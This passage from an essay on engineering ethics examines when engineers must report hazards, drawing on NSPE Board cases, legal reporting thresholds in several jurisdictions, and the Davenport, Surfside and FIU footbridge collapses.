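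A brief look can still justify raising a concern privately. In Case 14-12, NSPE's *Registration* opinion, a structural engineer informally visited a building renovation in a state where he had no license. He told the colleague who had asked for his opinion that he saw problems with the structural design. The colleague told the owner, who told the design engineer, who corrected the problems. The Board held that offering the opinion was not unethical because the safety issues were potentially serious, but that he should also have told the design engineer. He may have looked no more thoroughly than Engineer T did, but he was a structural engineer, and his concern reached someone who could check it before anyone's reputation suffered.

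### A measured risk and a suspected one

Doubt affects what an engineer should ask for. Suppose, using invented figures, that engineers have thoroughly tested one bridge wall and found a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a car will break through and kill someone. On another bridge, a pavement inspector notices a crack in the wall. The crack has a 1 in 20 chance of being serious, and if it is, the yearly chance of a death is 1 in 50. Otherwise the wall is safe. The overall yearly chance of a death at the cracked wall is therefore 1/20 × 1/50, also 1 in 1,000.

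Either wall would cost $200,000 to replace, but a $2,000 inspection would show whether the crack is serious. At the tested wall, the agency has to spend the full $200,000 to remove the risk. At the cracked wall, it can inspect first and replace the wall only if necessary, at an expected cost of $2,000 + 1/20 × $200,000, or $12,000. The same reduction in risk therefore costs about one-seventeenth as much at the cracked wall, which nobody has examined properly.

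So weak evidence can be a good reason to speak up, as long as somebody can easily improve it. The engineer at the tested wall should give the agency the figure and let it decide whether the risk is acceptable. The inspector at the cracked wall should explain what he saw, how little he checked and what inspection would settle the question, but he should not tell the agency to close the bridge as though he had already found a 1 in 50 danger.

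Nineteen out of twenty such warnings would be false alarms, but twenty inspections would cost only $40,000. If one crack in a thousand were serious, finding it would cost about $2 million in inspections, and engineers would need a reason to single out a particular crack. The pavement inspector in 97-13 had such a reason, because a car had just gone through the wall nearby.

When an engineer is unsure whether a hazard exists, the Board usually requires a step toward resolving the doubt. Engineer B had to recommend a test of the drums, the peer reviewer had to ask the designer, and Company B's engineers had to propose independent experts. But doubt can also reduce the duty. Because of it, the pavement inspector did not have to go to another authority at once, and it helped to justify secrecy in 13-9, where a settlement had sealed the findings about a structural failure. Reducing the duty is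 easiest to defend when a competent person already has the information and is acting on it, because otherwise the doubt may last until the structure fails.

### Is there a duty to investigate?

In 21-10, the frozen-sprinkler case, the Board required the engineer to warn the owner in writing but found no "duty to investigate or to recommend mitigation alternatives." It gave no reason for this limit. The engineer had credentials in fire protection and could probably have learned more by asking the builder one question, such as whether the pipes held water. Some sprinkler systems for cold spaces keep the pipes full of air until a sprinkler opens, so they have no water to freeze.

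One objection is that the ruling rewards engineers for not looking. If the duty to warn depends on what an engineer "reasonably believes," an engineer who avoids the garage never has to warn anyone. In the case of the drums, Engineer B already had the samples but had a motive not to test them, because a test might have forced a good client to notify the authorities.

The law can add to the temptation. Hoke (2016), general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), discussed a case in which an engineer observing a sewer project saw people working in an unsupported trench 13 feet deep. Water was pooling at the bottom, and earlier trenches at the site had collapsed. The engineer had the power to stop the work but did nothing. The trench collapsed later that day, killing a worker, and the court held the engineer's firm liable.

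Hoke then supposed that the engineer had no authority over the work and was visiting on other business. It might be "legally prudent" for that engineer not to get involved, because a court could treat even speaking to the foreman as accepting responsibility for the workers' safety. Hoke argued that the engineer must act anyway if he believes the danger is serious. But neither that argument nor the court's statement that a professional cannot stand by "with actual knowledge" of unsafe practices covers an engineer who was careful not to look into the trench.

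*Duty to Warn Involving Safety* (Vera, 2019) summarizes for Ontario engineers a 2015 case in which an English judge addressed part of this problem. An engineering firm had designed supports for a family's cellar but had no contract to supervise the builder. When the builder asked the firm to inspect one support, its engineer found no steel reinforcement. He told the builder to replace the support and follow the drawings, but he did not tell the family. The builder ignored him, and part of the house collapsed after the family had moved out.

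The judge did not hold the firm liable, because there was no sign of danger at the time of the visit and the engineer had no reason to expect the builder to ignore him. A mere possibility of future danger will usually not create a duty to warn. But the judge accepted that the duty can arise when a careful professional "ought to have known" of an obvious and significant danger. An engineer can't escape that test by refusing to look at something his job requires him to inspect. The test would probably not apply to the sprinkler pipes, because the engineer's job was to design a retaining wall.

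The Board's ruling has a reasonable defense. If an engineer who noticed a pipe had to investigate the whole sprinkler system without pay, engineers would have another reason to overlook possible hazards. A duty to write one letter is much easier to accept. The owner, who controls the house and can hire a specialist, is also the obvious person to investigate. The ruling still required the engineer to report what he had already seen.

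It would still be reasonable to expect an engineer to make a check that takes only a few minutes when the possible harm is serious and the engineer is competent to make it. An engineer who deliberately avoids such a check should have the same duty as one who made it and found the danger. By this standard, the sprinkler engineer should have asked the builder about the pipes, and Engineer B should have recommended testing the samples he already had. The pavement inspector did not need to calculate the wall's strength, which may have been beyond his ability. The Board required him to find out whether the agency had acted, but it did not require the sprinkler engineer, whose letter the owner might never read, to follow up.

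## How the danger sets the response, and where the duty ends

An engineer who decides to speak up about a hazard still has to decide whom to tell, how formally, and what to do if nobody acts. The Board has never published a scale for these decisions, but its opinions imply a graded response, a sequence of steps matched to the level of danger.

### From the client to several authorities at once

| Step | Danger that led to it | Case |
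|---|---|---|
| Tell the client | Stormwater might reach a community's drinking water | 24-01 |
| Put the warning in writing | Pipes might freeze and disable a house's sprinklers | 21-10 |
| Set a deadline | A barn roof might fall under severe snow | 07-10 |
| Go to the official in charge | A new water source might put lead in a city's supply | 20-4 |
| Go above that official | A building might collapse, though not imminently, and the official had not called back | 19-10 |
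| Alert several bodies at once | Traffic was crossing an earthquake-damaged bridge with no announced weight limit | 25-2 |

An engineer who only suspects a hazard should still have to tell the client, but NSPE's Board has not always required this. In 24-01, Engineer L began to worry about runoff during preliminary design, but the client ran short of money and suspended the work before Engineer L could estimate the risk. The Board thought it "might be prudent" to mention the worry to the client, but did not require it, because a concern was not yet a "fact." That is hard to reconcile with the drums case, where an untested suspicion was enough to oblige Engineer B to tell the client. The drums case is the better guide, because Engineer L could have raised the worry in one sentence, and the client could then have budgeted for protection before restarting the project.

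The level of danger mostly decides where an engineer starts and how long the engineer waits. After that, the engineer moves to the next step when the previous one fails, so the dangers in the table don't rise steadily from top to bottom. Lead in a city's water threatens far more people than one unstable building, yet the building's engineer had to go a step further because an official had ignored a phone call.

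The barn case called for slower escalation. NSPE wanted the barn's former owner to monitor it and go to county or state officials only if the town supervisor missed the written deadline. Even a limited danger can therefore be reported to the state if no one else acts on it.

### A bridge that was safe only within limits

The bridge in Case 25-2 connected a regional hospital and several supply depots to areas hit by an earthquake. Engineer V, who had more than thirty years of experience in structural design, saw no cracks in the main supports and only minor surface damage. Working out how much weight the bridge could carry would take several weeks of tests and simulations, which V's contract did not cover. Meanwhile, relief trucks were taking a detour that added four hours to deliveries of food, water and medical supplies. State officials pressed V to approve reopening the bridge at once,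 and the Governor's office argued that keeping it closed was itself a risk to public safety.

Engineer V recommended reopening the bridge with a weight limit and continued monitoring until other engineers had finished the analysis. NSPE's Board called this "a reasonable, balanced approach." The agency then reopened it without telling drivers about any limit. V found out but took no action, because V's contract was complete and the agency had hired another firm for the analysis.

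The Board held that V's silence was unethical. V's advice protected the public only if the agency "faithfully and fully followed" the limit and the monitoring. V had judged the bridge safe enough for light traffic but never for a loaded tanker, and the agency kept relying on V's approval after it dropped the limit. Section II.1.a fits these facts well, because the agency had overruled half of V's advice and so endangered anyone on the bridge. V had to notify all the pertinent authorities, above all whoever controlled the traffic.

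An engineer who calls something safe on a condition can therefore acquire a new duty on learning that the condition has not been met. The Board did not say whether the engineer has to check. V happened to find out that the limit was missing, but an engineer who never heard about it would presumably have had nothing to report. A simple remedy is to name in the recommendation the person who will enforce the limit, and to ask that person to confirm before the bridge opens that it is in force.

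The Board's reasoning about compliance with the weight limit is awkward. It cited the scaffolding case, where trucks were using a parkway that banned them, and concluded that it would be "naive to presume full compliance" with a burdensome limit. But if the bridge is safe only with full compliance, and full compliance is unrealistic, V should not have recommended reopening it. V could avoid this problem by setting the limit well below the weight the bridge could probably carry, or by asking for police to turn heavy trucks away. A sign alone had not kept log trucks off the rotten bridge in 00-5. Trucks full of drinking water are heavy, so the vehicles that justified reopening the bridge may have been the most likely to exceed the limit.

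### When caution does harm

In many of the Board's cases, such as that of the software tester in 96-4, caution only adds expense or delay, but closing the earthquake bridge might cause deaths. The Board accepted this, writing that a closure has an "actual, real (negative) impact" on the public, which the engineer should consider. It called public pressure over the detour legitimate but secondary.

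Some invented figures show how to weigh the harm that caution causes. Suppose that four weeks of detours would cause two deaths by delaying medical supplies. A collapse would kill ten people on the bridge and also bring back the detour, for a total of twelve deaths. Suppose also that the chance of collapse in those four weeks is 1 in 200 with the weight limit and 1 in 10 without it.

| Decision | Expected deaths |
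|---|---|
| Keep the bridge closed | 2 |
| Open it with the limit | 12 × 1/200 = 0.06 |
| Open it without the limit | 12 × 1/10 = 1.2 |

Dropping the limit makes the open bridge twenty times as dangerous, but closing it would be worse. On these figures, V should urge the authorities to enforce the limit. V should ask them to close the bridge only if enforcement proves impossible and the chance of collapse without the limit is above 1 in 6, which is higher than V thought. The Board told V whom to notify but not what to ask them to do, and a report that only called the bridge unsafe might have led to the closure V had advised against.

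The figure for late supplies is the least reliable in the calculation, because V, a structural engineer, would have to get it from the state officials, who wanted the bridge open. V could at least ask them whether lighter trucks could carry the most urgent supplies.

### Shelters that become less safe with time

The disaster shelters in Case 25-3 were also safe only under a condition, in this case a time limit. Engineer S had designed them for six to nine months of use, but the nonprofit planned to use them for two to three years because housing was scarce and funding was late. Engineer S warned the nonprofit's leaders at a final meeting, and they ordered construction anyway. Engineer S then sealed the final documents, which stated the design life.

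NSPE's Board saw nothing wrong with designing a shelter for short use, as long as the documents restricted it to that use. The danger came from staying too long. Suppose a storm strong enough to wreck a new shelter has a 4 percent chance of hitting in any year. Over nine months, the chance is about 3 percent. If the materials weaken so that the yearly chance of failure doubles each year, to 8 percent in the second and 16 percent in the third, the chance over three years is 1 − 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84, or about 26 percent. A family that stays three years instead of nine months stays four times as long but faces more than eight times the risk, not counting the risk from mold.

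The Board accepted the drawings as enough notice to the authorities and did not require Engineer S to contact the families directly. This was generous to Engineer S, because the drawings showed how long the shelters would last, but nothing in the facts shows that the authorities knew the nonprofit planned to use them for longer. An official who saw "6–9 months" on plans for a temporary shelter would have no reason to object. The nonprofit had said it would not tell local governments about the risks, and Engineer S could have told them about the planned use in a two-sentence letter. Engineer V had to report an ignored limit after the fact, so it seems odd to ask less of Engineer S, who knew in advance that the client would ignore one.

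The Board's advice on withdrawing is also less clear than it looks. It said Engineer S "may continue" on the project to help find fixes, but must withdraw if the nonprofit refuses to tell the occupants. The nonprofit had already refused, so the conclusion, read literally, required Engineer S to leave unless the nonprofit's leaders changed their minds. To support staying on, the Board cited 98-9, saying that the engineer in that case kept working "once the public was notified." But nobody notified the public in 98-9, and the Board condemned both engineers for that.

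There is still a good argument for staying. Engineer S knew the shelters' weak points better than anyone and could improve their ventilation or strengthen them before the second year. An engineer who withdraws can no longer do that, and the families remain where they are. If Engineer S has to withdraw, telling the authorities why would at least give someone else the chance to act.

### When the engineer has done enough

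NSPE's Board has tried to say where the duty ends in two opinions about the same water supply. In the first, Case 20-4, a water commission had overruled its chief engineer and a consultant, who feared that an early switch to river water would put lead in the supply. The Board wrote that formal presentations to the commission and the state regulator would satisfy their duty to report. But in the next sentence it added that if the commission still would not change its plans, "the gravity of the danger" obliged them to pursue the matter further. It did not explain how, and it left this further duty out of its conclusions.

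Two years later the Board returned to the consultant, Engineer B, in NSPE's *Professional Responsibility if Appropriate Authority Fails to Act* (2023), Case 22-5. By then Engineer B had warned the commissioners at a public meeting, sent them a letter about the danger of even brief lead exposure, especially for children, and sent the report to the state. The commission dismissed Engineer B's firm and hired another, which reported that there was too little information to predict the risk's severity. Several months later, Engineer B read in the newspaper that the state's engineer in charge of water supply had approved the switch, with five years for the commission to improve the treatment.

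The Board concluded that Engineer B had done enough. "Clear reporting" of an unresolved risk to the appropriate authorities satisfies the engineer's obligation, and anything more is "a personal choice as a citizen." Engineer B could write to more senior people in the state department, approach other political bodies or speak to the public, but did not have to.

The Board added that Engineer B should consider whether the reports were clear enough that nobody could have misunderstood them, and whether another engineer might reasonably see the risk differently. On the second point, the new firm had said only that it could not predict the severity. It had not found the water safe, and its uncertainty is a reason to study the water before children drink it.

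The Board wanted Engineer B to get the employer's "full knowledge and concurrence" before going further. City M was a major client of that employer, so the firm had a strong financial reason to refuse. The Board then wrote that nothing in its opinion should restrain a whistleblower when public safety is at risk. These two statements are difficult to follow together, because an engineer whose firm has refused permission is the sort of person who might become a whistleblower. The Board's view of speaking publicly isn't settled either. In its later opinion on the engineer who criticized a bridge in a video, NSPE described an obligation to speak out on matters of public policy as "not absolute."

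### Officials who reject a warning and officials who ignore it

Three earlier rulings seem to demand more than Case 22-5 does. In the case of the overloaded sewers, which TU Delft's *NSPE Verdict* reproduces in part, the Board wanted the engineer to go "considerably farther" than telling the city's leaders. In the case of the rotten bridge, NSPE listed half a dozen bodies to alert. In Case 98-9, the city engineer already knew about the flawed tower, but NSPE still wanted higher authorities to be told about it.

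The first two cases are fairly easy to reconcile with 22-5. The sewer engineer had told the state nothing, though it had the power to intervene. For the rotten bridge, the Board gave a long list of authorities to notify but never said what the engineer should do if all of them refused. The unstable building fits as well, since leaving a message for an official who doesn't call back is hardly clear reporting.

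The tower case is harder, because NSPE justified reporting to higher authorities by the magnitude of the situation. A threat to a city's drinking water is also of great magnitude. If magnitude alone can require such a report, Engineer B should have written to the head of the state department.

A better distinction is what the officials had done. The city engineer in 98-9 had doubts about the secrecy but went along with the client, so no official was independently protecting the office workers. In 22-5, a state engineer responsible for water supply had received the report and made a decision. Either the state engineer or Engineer B may have been wrong, but regulation would be unworkable if every engineer who lost an argument had a duty to keep reopening it.

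That defense supports a limit, though perhaps not one as early as the Board's. Suppose the untreated water would harm 200 children, and a letter to the head of the state department has a 1 in 50 chance of stopping the switch. The letter would take an afternoon and protect four children on average. A tenth letter, to an official with no power over water, might have almost no chance of helping. It would make more sense for the duty to last until everyone with the power to act has considered the danger.

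The Board also tied its ruling to the fact that Engineer B's firm no longer worked for the commission. The chief engineer presumably still did. The duty in 20-4 to pursue the matter may still apply to someone who, unlike a dismissed consultant, has to keep supplying water they believe is unsafe. The Board did not return to the chief engineer in 22-5.

New facts should also reopen the question. The state approved the switch together with a five-year plan for better treatment. If the commission abandoned the plan in its second year, the approval would lose its basis, much as V's did when the agency dropped the weight limit. An engineer who learned of this would have something to report that the state had not yet considered.

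### Telling clients in advance

A client is less likely to feel betrayed by a report to the authorities if the engineer explained the duty at the start. In NSPE's *Disclosure*, Case 99-7, a consulting engineer told each new client that he would have to report any danger to public health and safety. He added that the client should therefore "exercise judgment and discretion when providing information to him" about possible violations of the law.

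The Board found this ethical. It called his comments reasonable and accurate, and noted that an engineer's clients, unlike a lawyer's, have no legal protection for what they confide. It was not convinced that the advice amounted to a "wink" telling clients to hide their violations.

The first half of the warning is fair, but the second half is more troubling, whatever the engineer intended. The owner in 89-7 told his engineer about dangerous wiring and machinery in an apartment building. If the engineer had given him this advice first, the owner might well have kept quiet, and the engineer would have had nothing to report while the tenants lived with the defects. The Board considered the effect on the engineer's integrity and on his clients, but not on people like those tenants.

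Any reporting duty gives some clients a reason to keep quiet, and a client who already knows the Code has that reason even if the engineer never mentions the duty. But the engineer doesn't have to encourage silence. He could tell clients that he must report serious dangers that remain uncorrected, and ask them to mention hazards early, while there is time to fix them. An owner who heard this would have a reason to talk about the wiring, because repairing it promptly might make a report unnecessary.

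## Reporting thresholds in law, and three collapses that tested engineers' judgment

Lawmakers must define danger more precisely than the Board does, because an official who evacuates a building or stops work at a factory may have to defend the decision in court. Legal definitions specify some of the four factors and leave the rest to judgment.

### Imminent danger at work

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the main US law on workplace safety. Section 13 of that law, *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, lets a federal court stop any practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately" or before OSHA's ordinary enforcement could remove the danger.

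Magnitude is the clearest part of the test, while the law gives no figure for probability. OSHA's *Imminent Danger* defines serious physical harm as damage so severe that a person cannot use part of the body, or cannot use it very well. One worker at risk is enough. Imminence depends on how fast the agency can work, and OSHA's example is harm that could occur before it could investigate. A trench wall likely to fail in three weeks would be an imminent danger if ordinary enforcement takes six weeks, but not if it takes one. This is close to the idea of the last useful warning.

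An inspector who concludes that such a danger exists must tell the affected workers as well as the employer, without waiting for a court. A worker who may be hurt can sue if the Secretary of Labor arbitrarily refuses to seek a court order. Section II.1.a of the NSPE Code, by contrast, mentions employers, clients and authorities but not the people in danger. The duty in section 13 falls on government inspectors, so it does not bind a consulting engineer who visits the factory.

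### Dangerous buildings

The International Code Council writes model building codes for states and cities to adopt. Under its 2009 definition, given in *IBC Interpretation 23-10* (2010), a building is "dangerous" if it has partly or wholly collapsed, moved off its foundation or lost the support of the ground. It is also dangerous if there is "a significant risk of collapse, detachment or dislodgment" of any part under service loads (roughly, the loads of normal use). The newer version that Seattle printed also counts the loads from imminent snow and wind.

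This definition gives little indication of how severe a danger must be. It covers ornamentation, so a loose stone above a doorway can make a building dangerous, just as a failing column can. The definition puts no number on "significant" and does not specify how much evidence is needed. It also creates no duty to report the danger to anyone. Its purpose is to classify buildings so that officials know when they can order repairs.

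The International Code Council's *2018 International Property Maintenance Code* (2018) separately defines "imminent danger" as any condition that could cause serious or life-threatening injury or death at any time. The harm must be grave but need only be possible, so a literal reading would cover a steep staircase. Officials have to read the definition more narrowly, because the code lets them order people out of a building in imminent danger.

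### Duties to report

Miami-Dade County, Florida, has a rule that looks like a more complete version of II.1.a in the NSPE Code. The rule, reproduced in the City of Homestead's *Miami-Dade County Code Ordinance Section 8-11 (f) Recertification of Buildings and Components*, requires any engineer or architect who inspects an existing building to tell the building official about findings that, "if left unaddressed, would endanger life or property." The NSPE Code also uses the phrase "endanger life or property," but the county's rule applies even if nobody has overruled the engineer.

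After informing the owner, the engineer has ten days to report the problem, but need not do so if they learn that someone has acted to fix it as the code requires. If there is an "actual or immediate danger" of collapse, or a health, windstorm or fire hazard, the engineer must report it within 24 hours of discovery. The county can fine an engineer who does not report, and the building official must report the violation to the engineer's licensing agency.

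The ten-day limit improves on the Board's "reasonable period of time" by giving a number. The trigger for reporting is less precise, because almost any rust will endanger a building if nobody ever treats it. A cautious engineer might therefore report most of what they find in an inspection.

British Columbia's Professional Governance Act requires engineers and members of several other professions to report another professional to the relevant regulator when they have reasonable and probable grounds to believe that the person's continued practice might pose a risk of significant harm to the environment, the public or a group of people. The Act is clearer than the NSPE Code about the belief required, but it covers only danger from a professional's practice, so an engineer who sees an old roof sagging from age may have nobody to report.

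In England, the Building Safety Act 2022 introduced mandatory occurrence reporting for higher-risk buildings, which are mostly residential buildings at least 18 meters or seven stories tall. The people responsible for the building must report a structural or fire-spread problem that has killed or seriously injured a significant number of people, or is likely to if nobody resolves it. They must notify the Building Safety Regulator as soon as they can, then send a full report within ten days. A balcony that might fall with one person on it probably would not qualify, though it would endanger life under II.1.a.

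| Rule | Factors it fixes | Belief or evidence | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace law | Magnitude, and imminence relative to enforcement | The inspector concludes that harm is reasonably to be expected | Workers, the employer and the Secretary of Labor |
| Model code, "dangerous" | Probability, loosely ("significant risk") | Not stated | Nobody |
| Model code, "imminent danger" | Magnitude, and imminence loosely ("at any time") | Not stated | Nobody, but officials can order people out |
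| Miami-Dade | Imminence, through two deadlines | Findings from an inspection | The building official |
| British Columbia | Magnitude, loosely ("significant harm") | Reasonable and probable grounds | The professional regulator |
| England | Magnitude, including the number of people | Harm is likely if nobody acts | The Building Safety Regulator |

These rules specify how severe the harm must be and how many days an engineer has to report the hazard in writing, but none gives a numerical probability.

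### Davenport, 2023

Part of a six-story apartment building in Davenport, Iowa, collapsed on May 28, 2023, according to a lawsuit posted by the law firm SMBB (2023). Three people died and another lost a leg.

According to Nebraska Public Media's *Davenport inspection records show complaints, structural issues at collapsed apartment building*, MidAmerican Energy had warned almost four months earlier, on February 2, that a brick wall on the southwest side had reached a dangerous point. Its crews refused to work there until someone shored it up. The owner's engineering firm, Select Structural, made an emergency visit. Its engineer, David Valliere, wrote that two beams needed strengthening, but that the problem was "not an imminent threat to the building or its residents."

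On February 28, Valliere reported a void behind the wall. According to ENR's *Engineering Reports Highlight Iowa Building's Problems Before Partial Collapse*, he thought clay brick had collapsed between the west wall and an inner layer of concrete blocks. In the week before the building fell, a structural engineer's report indicated that a wall was at imminent risk of crumbling. AP (2023) found that neither the owner nor the city warned the residents.

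A later engineering study blamed the collapse on the removal of part of the brick wall, which it attributed to a poor understanding of the building's original structural design. Winona Journal's *Consultants* adds that shoring up the section could have prevented the collapse. The investigators also criticized the repair documents, which were too thin for city inspectors to check the work easily. No qualified design professional was on site during the repairs, according to The Gazette, and the contractor worked in an "unsafe, incomplete, and improper manner."

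A lower threshold would probably not have helped in February. Valliere thought the building was safe with the repairs, so he would presumably have given the same answer if the test had been "significant risk" instead of "imminent threat." He needed better evidence about what the wall was holding up. If the brick is only an outer layer, loose brick threatens people on the sidewalk, and a fence will protect them. If the brick carries the floors, everyone inside is in danger, and so is anyone who removes it without first supporting the floors.

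Clearer wording was most likely to help in the last week. A city official who reads that a wall may crumble could reasonably picture falling bricks. An instruction that the tenants on that side should leave until somebody braced the wall would have been much harder to misread, but it also needed to reach the tenants. MidAmerican kept its own workers away from the wall in February without having to prove that the building would fall. The tenants, who had more at stake, lived behind it for another 115 days.

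The owner later sued Select Structural, claiming that he had relied on its advice in trying to maintain the building, The Gazette reported. This is only an allegation, but it shows why telling an owner that a danger is "not imminent" is risky without a deadline for the repairs. The owner can easily take the phrase to mean that nothing serious will happen.

### Surfside, 2021

Champlain Towers South was a 136-unit condominium in Surfside, Florida, with 12 stories and a penthouse. Its middle and east parts collapsed shortly after 1 a.m. on June 24, 2021, killing 98 people. The west part remained standing.

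An engineer, Frank Morabito, had surveyed the building in 2018 and written a nine-page report dated October 8. His firm examined about half of the apartments, along with the roof, the pool deck and the garage below it. The report starts with leaking windows, cracked balcony tiles, stucco and missing hooks for window washers. On page seven, Morabito wrote that failed waterproofing was "causing major structural damage" to the concrete slab under the pool deck and entrance drive. He warned that unless the waterproofing was replaced "in the near future," the concrete's deterioration would "expand exponentially." He also found abundant cracking in the garage's columns, beams and walls, most of which needed repair "in a timely fashion."

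Morabito gave no date for any of this and did not discuss whether people could safely stay. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report showed 'major' damage before Florida condo collapse* noted that he had not warned of imminent danger.

On November 13, Chouela (2018) emailed the engineer's report to Ross Prieto, the town's building official, under the subject line *Champlain Tower Sounth* [sic]. Two days later Prieto attended a meeting of the condominium's board. The minutes, in WHYY's *Surfside official told residents their building was safe, despite engineer's warning*, record that he had reviewed the report and that the building appeared to be "in very good shape." Prieto then wrote to the town manager that the meeting "went very well," as Michigan Public (2021) reported. After the collapse he told the Miami Herald that he had not been aware of the report. Prieto was a licensed building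 inspector and plans examiner, but not an engineer.

### What the federal investigation found

The National Institute of Standards and Technology released its technical findings in June 2026, after five years of work. NIST (2026) concluded that the building had been too weak since its construction. In some places the original design gave the pool deck less than half the strength the building code required. The builders then placed the top layer of steel bars too deep in the slab, under about 2 inches of concrete instead of ¾ inch, and ran too few bars over the columns. Heavy planters that were not on the drawings added weight, as did new pavers and sand laid during a repair of the deck in the 1990s.

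Corrosion probably removed what little strength remained. In early June 2021, the slab broke around one of its supporting columns, a failure called punching shear. A second connection failed about a week before the collapse. The surrounding slab held for a while, then gave way on June 24 and damaged the joints at the foot of the tower. NIST ruled out vibrations from construction next door, sinkholes and the ongoing roof repairs. It has not yet published its final report, which will include recommendations for building codes.

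In the 2018 survey, Morabito saw the corrosion and the leaks but not the much larger problem, that the slab had been too weak when new. His firm reviewed the structural drawings and caught one design error, the lack of a slope for drainage. But it had set out to document needed repairs, and nothing in the report suggests that it recalculated the slab's strength. The engineers who later checked the design for NIST found weaknesses throughout the deck. Morabito's proposed repair called for a new concrete overlay with pavers on sand, so anyone designing that work would have had good reason to calculate the slab's strength before adding the weight.

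Miami-Dade's current reporting rule probably would not have saved the building. Morabito's warning seems to fit the ten-day duty, since he expected the damage to spread if nobody acted. If the condominium's board received the report on the day he dated it, he would have had to send it to Prieto by October 18. Prieto got it 26 days after that, still more than two and a half years before the collapse, and did not act on it.

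Another part of the same ordinance might have done more. When a required inspection leads to structural repairs, the engineer must now tell the official in writing whether people can safely occupy the building in the meantime, and the letter is valid for no more than 180 days. Morabito's report left that question open, but under this rule he would have had to answer it, and to do so again every 180 days until the repairs were finished. He might have said yes, as Valliere did in Davenport. But an engineer who has to sign such a statement has a strong reason to calculate the slab's strength first.

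### Three weeks of warning signs

NIST also pieced together what people at the building had noticed before it fell.

| Time before the collapse | What people saw or heard |
|---|---|
| Three weeks | A long crack in a planter wall, and a jammed gate with one side slightly lower |
| One week | The gate jammed again, now about an inch lower, and water running down one garage column |
| 17 to 11 hours | A planter separated from the pool deck |
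| 9 hours | A leak from a crack in the garage ceiling |
| 3 hours | The same leak pouring like a faucet |
| 8 to 9 minutes | Crackling sounds |
| 6 minutes | The parking deck fallen in, and the first emergency call |

Three weeks was more than enough time to evacuate the building, though too short to rebuild the pool deck. By then the threat was imminent by any definition, and a competent engineer who knew about the gate, the planter and the column together would probably have called the building official that day. But a resident would see a sticking gate as a minor repair, and NIST gathered these observations from separate interviews and photographs after the collapse.

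*NIST Releases Technical Findings on What Caused the 2021 Partial Collapse* (2026), a post on an ASCE members' forum, makes the same point, that understanding such signals takes technical expertise. Miami-Dade's 24-hour rule would apply to an engineer who inspected the deck, but it doesn't require anyone to call one in. The cheapest improvement may be a notice in the garage that lists a few changes to look for, such as a door that suddenly sticks or a new stream of water, and gives an engineer's phone number.

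### The grand jury and the licensing board

A Miami-Dade grand jury that studied the collapse in 2021 concluded that people could and should have taken steps over the building's 40 years to keep it sound, according to the State Attorney's Office's *Statement from Katherine Fernandez Rundle Regarding the Miami-Dade Grand Jury Report* (2021). The Real Deal's *How to prevent another Surfside tragedy* (2021) explains that the jury blamed nobody and that its recommendations were not binding.

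The grand jury wanted engineers to notify the building official within 24 hours of finding a building unsafe to occupy. It also called the staff of the county's unsafe-buildings division "woefully insufficient," according to Multi-Housing News' *Champlain Towers Panel Urges Building Safety Reforms*. The division had one inspector in 2020. The reporting rule depends on adequate staffing, because if it brought in hundreds of extra reports, a single inspector reading them all could be late in reaching an urgent one.

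Disciplining an engineer over a report on an old building is still difficult in Florida. Most of the state licensing board's rules on engineers' responsibilities cover the design of new projects. The engineer John Pistorino wrote that, according to the board's prosecuting attorney, probable cause is hard to find without rules for reports on damaged buildings, even when a complaint may be valid. The board was drafting such rules in January 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Board Drafting Rules That Could Stem Bogus Engineering Reports in Claims* (2026). Exaggerated damage reports in insurance disputes were the immediate reason, but a standard for what a report must contain could also help with reports that understate a danger.

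### The footbridge in Miami, 2018

The engineers working on Florida International University's concrete footbridge had the clearest physical evidence of the three cases. Contractors moved the bridge's main span into place over a busy road on March 10, 2018. Cracks had already appeared at one end, and they grew after the move. On March 13, the designer's lead engineer left a voicemail for an employee of the state transportation department, saying that the cracks would need repair but that he saw no safety issue. The employee was away and did not hear the message until after the collapse.

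At a meeting on the morning of March 15, the designers again told the contractor and representatives of the university and the state that the cracks posed no safety concern. A few hours later, the span fell while a crew was tightening steel rods inside the cracked section and traffic was passing underneath. One worker and five people in vehicles died.

The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the designers had miscalculated both the load on the connection that failed and the connection's strength. Another firm had checked the design inadequately. The cracks were about 40 times as large as engineers commonly accept. The investigators faulted the designer, the contractor, the university and the state for not stopping work and closing the road.

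A duty to report would have changed nothing here, because the engineer told the state about the cracks in a voicemail. If the employee had heard it in time, it would more likely have reassured him than made him close the road. There was also little need for more evidence, since everyone at the meeting knew about the cracks. But the main person interpreting them was the one whose design they called into question. An engineer from outside the project might have seen them as a sign that the calculations were wrong.

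A lower threshold for closing the road could have saved the six people, and invented figures can illustrate how low it should have been. Suppose that closing the road for three days, while an outsider checked the design, would cause 0.01 deaths through accidents on the detour, and that a collapse would kill six people. Closing the road is then safer if the chance of collapse in those three days is above 0.01/6, or 1 in 600, so the designer would have to be more than 99.8 percent sure that the bridge would stand to justify leaving the road open. An engineer who is only 95 percent sure might naturally say "We don't think it is a safety issue," even though the road should be closed at that level of confidence.

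### The buildings that did not fall

A study of collapses such as those in Davenport and Surfside will make engineers look slower to call a danger imminent than they are. Nobody investigates when an engineer correctly judges that a building can wait for repairs, so the study leaves out those judgments, even if they are nearly all of the judgments engineers make.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 large apartment buildings collapses within three years of an inspection, and that the engineer's report mentioned major structural damage in every one of them. If 1 in 5 of the buildings that stay up had a similar report, a building with such a report would still have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of collapse. Someone who reads only the files of collapsed buildings will find the warning every time and won't see how often it appears in buildings that stay up. The real share is unknown, but crumbling concrete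 is common in South Florida's oceanfront buildings, as The Real Deal noted. If officials emptied every building with such a report, they would move the residents of about 2,000 buildings to protect those of one. It would be much more sensible to check the design of all 2,000.

The rarer a sign is in sound buildings, the stronger the reaction it deserves. Suppose that a gate dropping an inch, a planter wall splitting and water streaming down a column appear together in only 1 in 10,000 sound buildings, but in every building about to collapse. On the same figures, a building with all three signs has an even chance of collapsing. The signs at Surfside in June 2021 were therefore probably much stronger evidence of danger than the 2018 report, although both look equally damning now.

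Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know it happened, adds to the problem. After the collapse, NIST considered two dozen ways the failure might have started and loaded full-scale replicas of the slab's connections until they broke. Morabito's firm had tapped the undersides of balconies with a golf club to find loose concrete. His sentence about the pool deck concerned waterproofing, and the deck was one of many items on his list, but it's easy to read the sentence now as a prediction of the collapse. Hindsight is less of a concern with the footbridge, because the cracks were far outside normal limits on the day the engineers discussed them.

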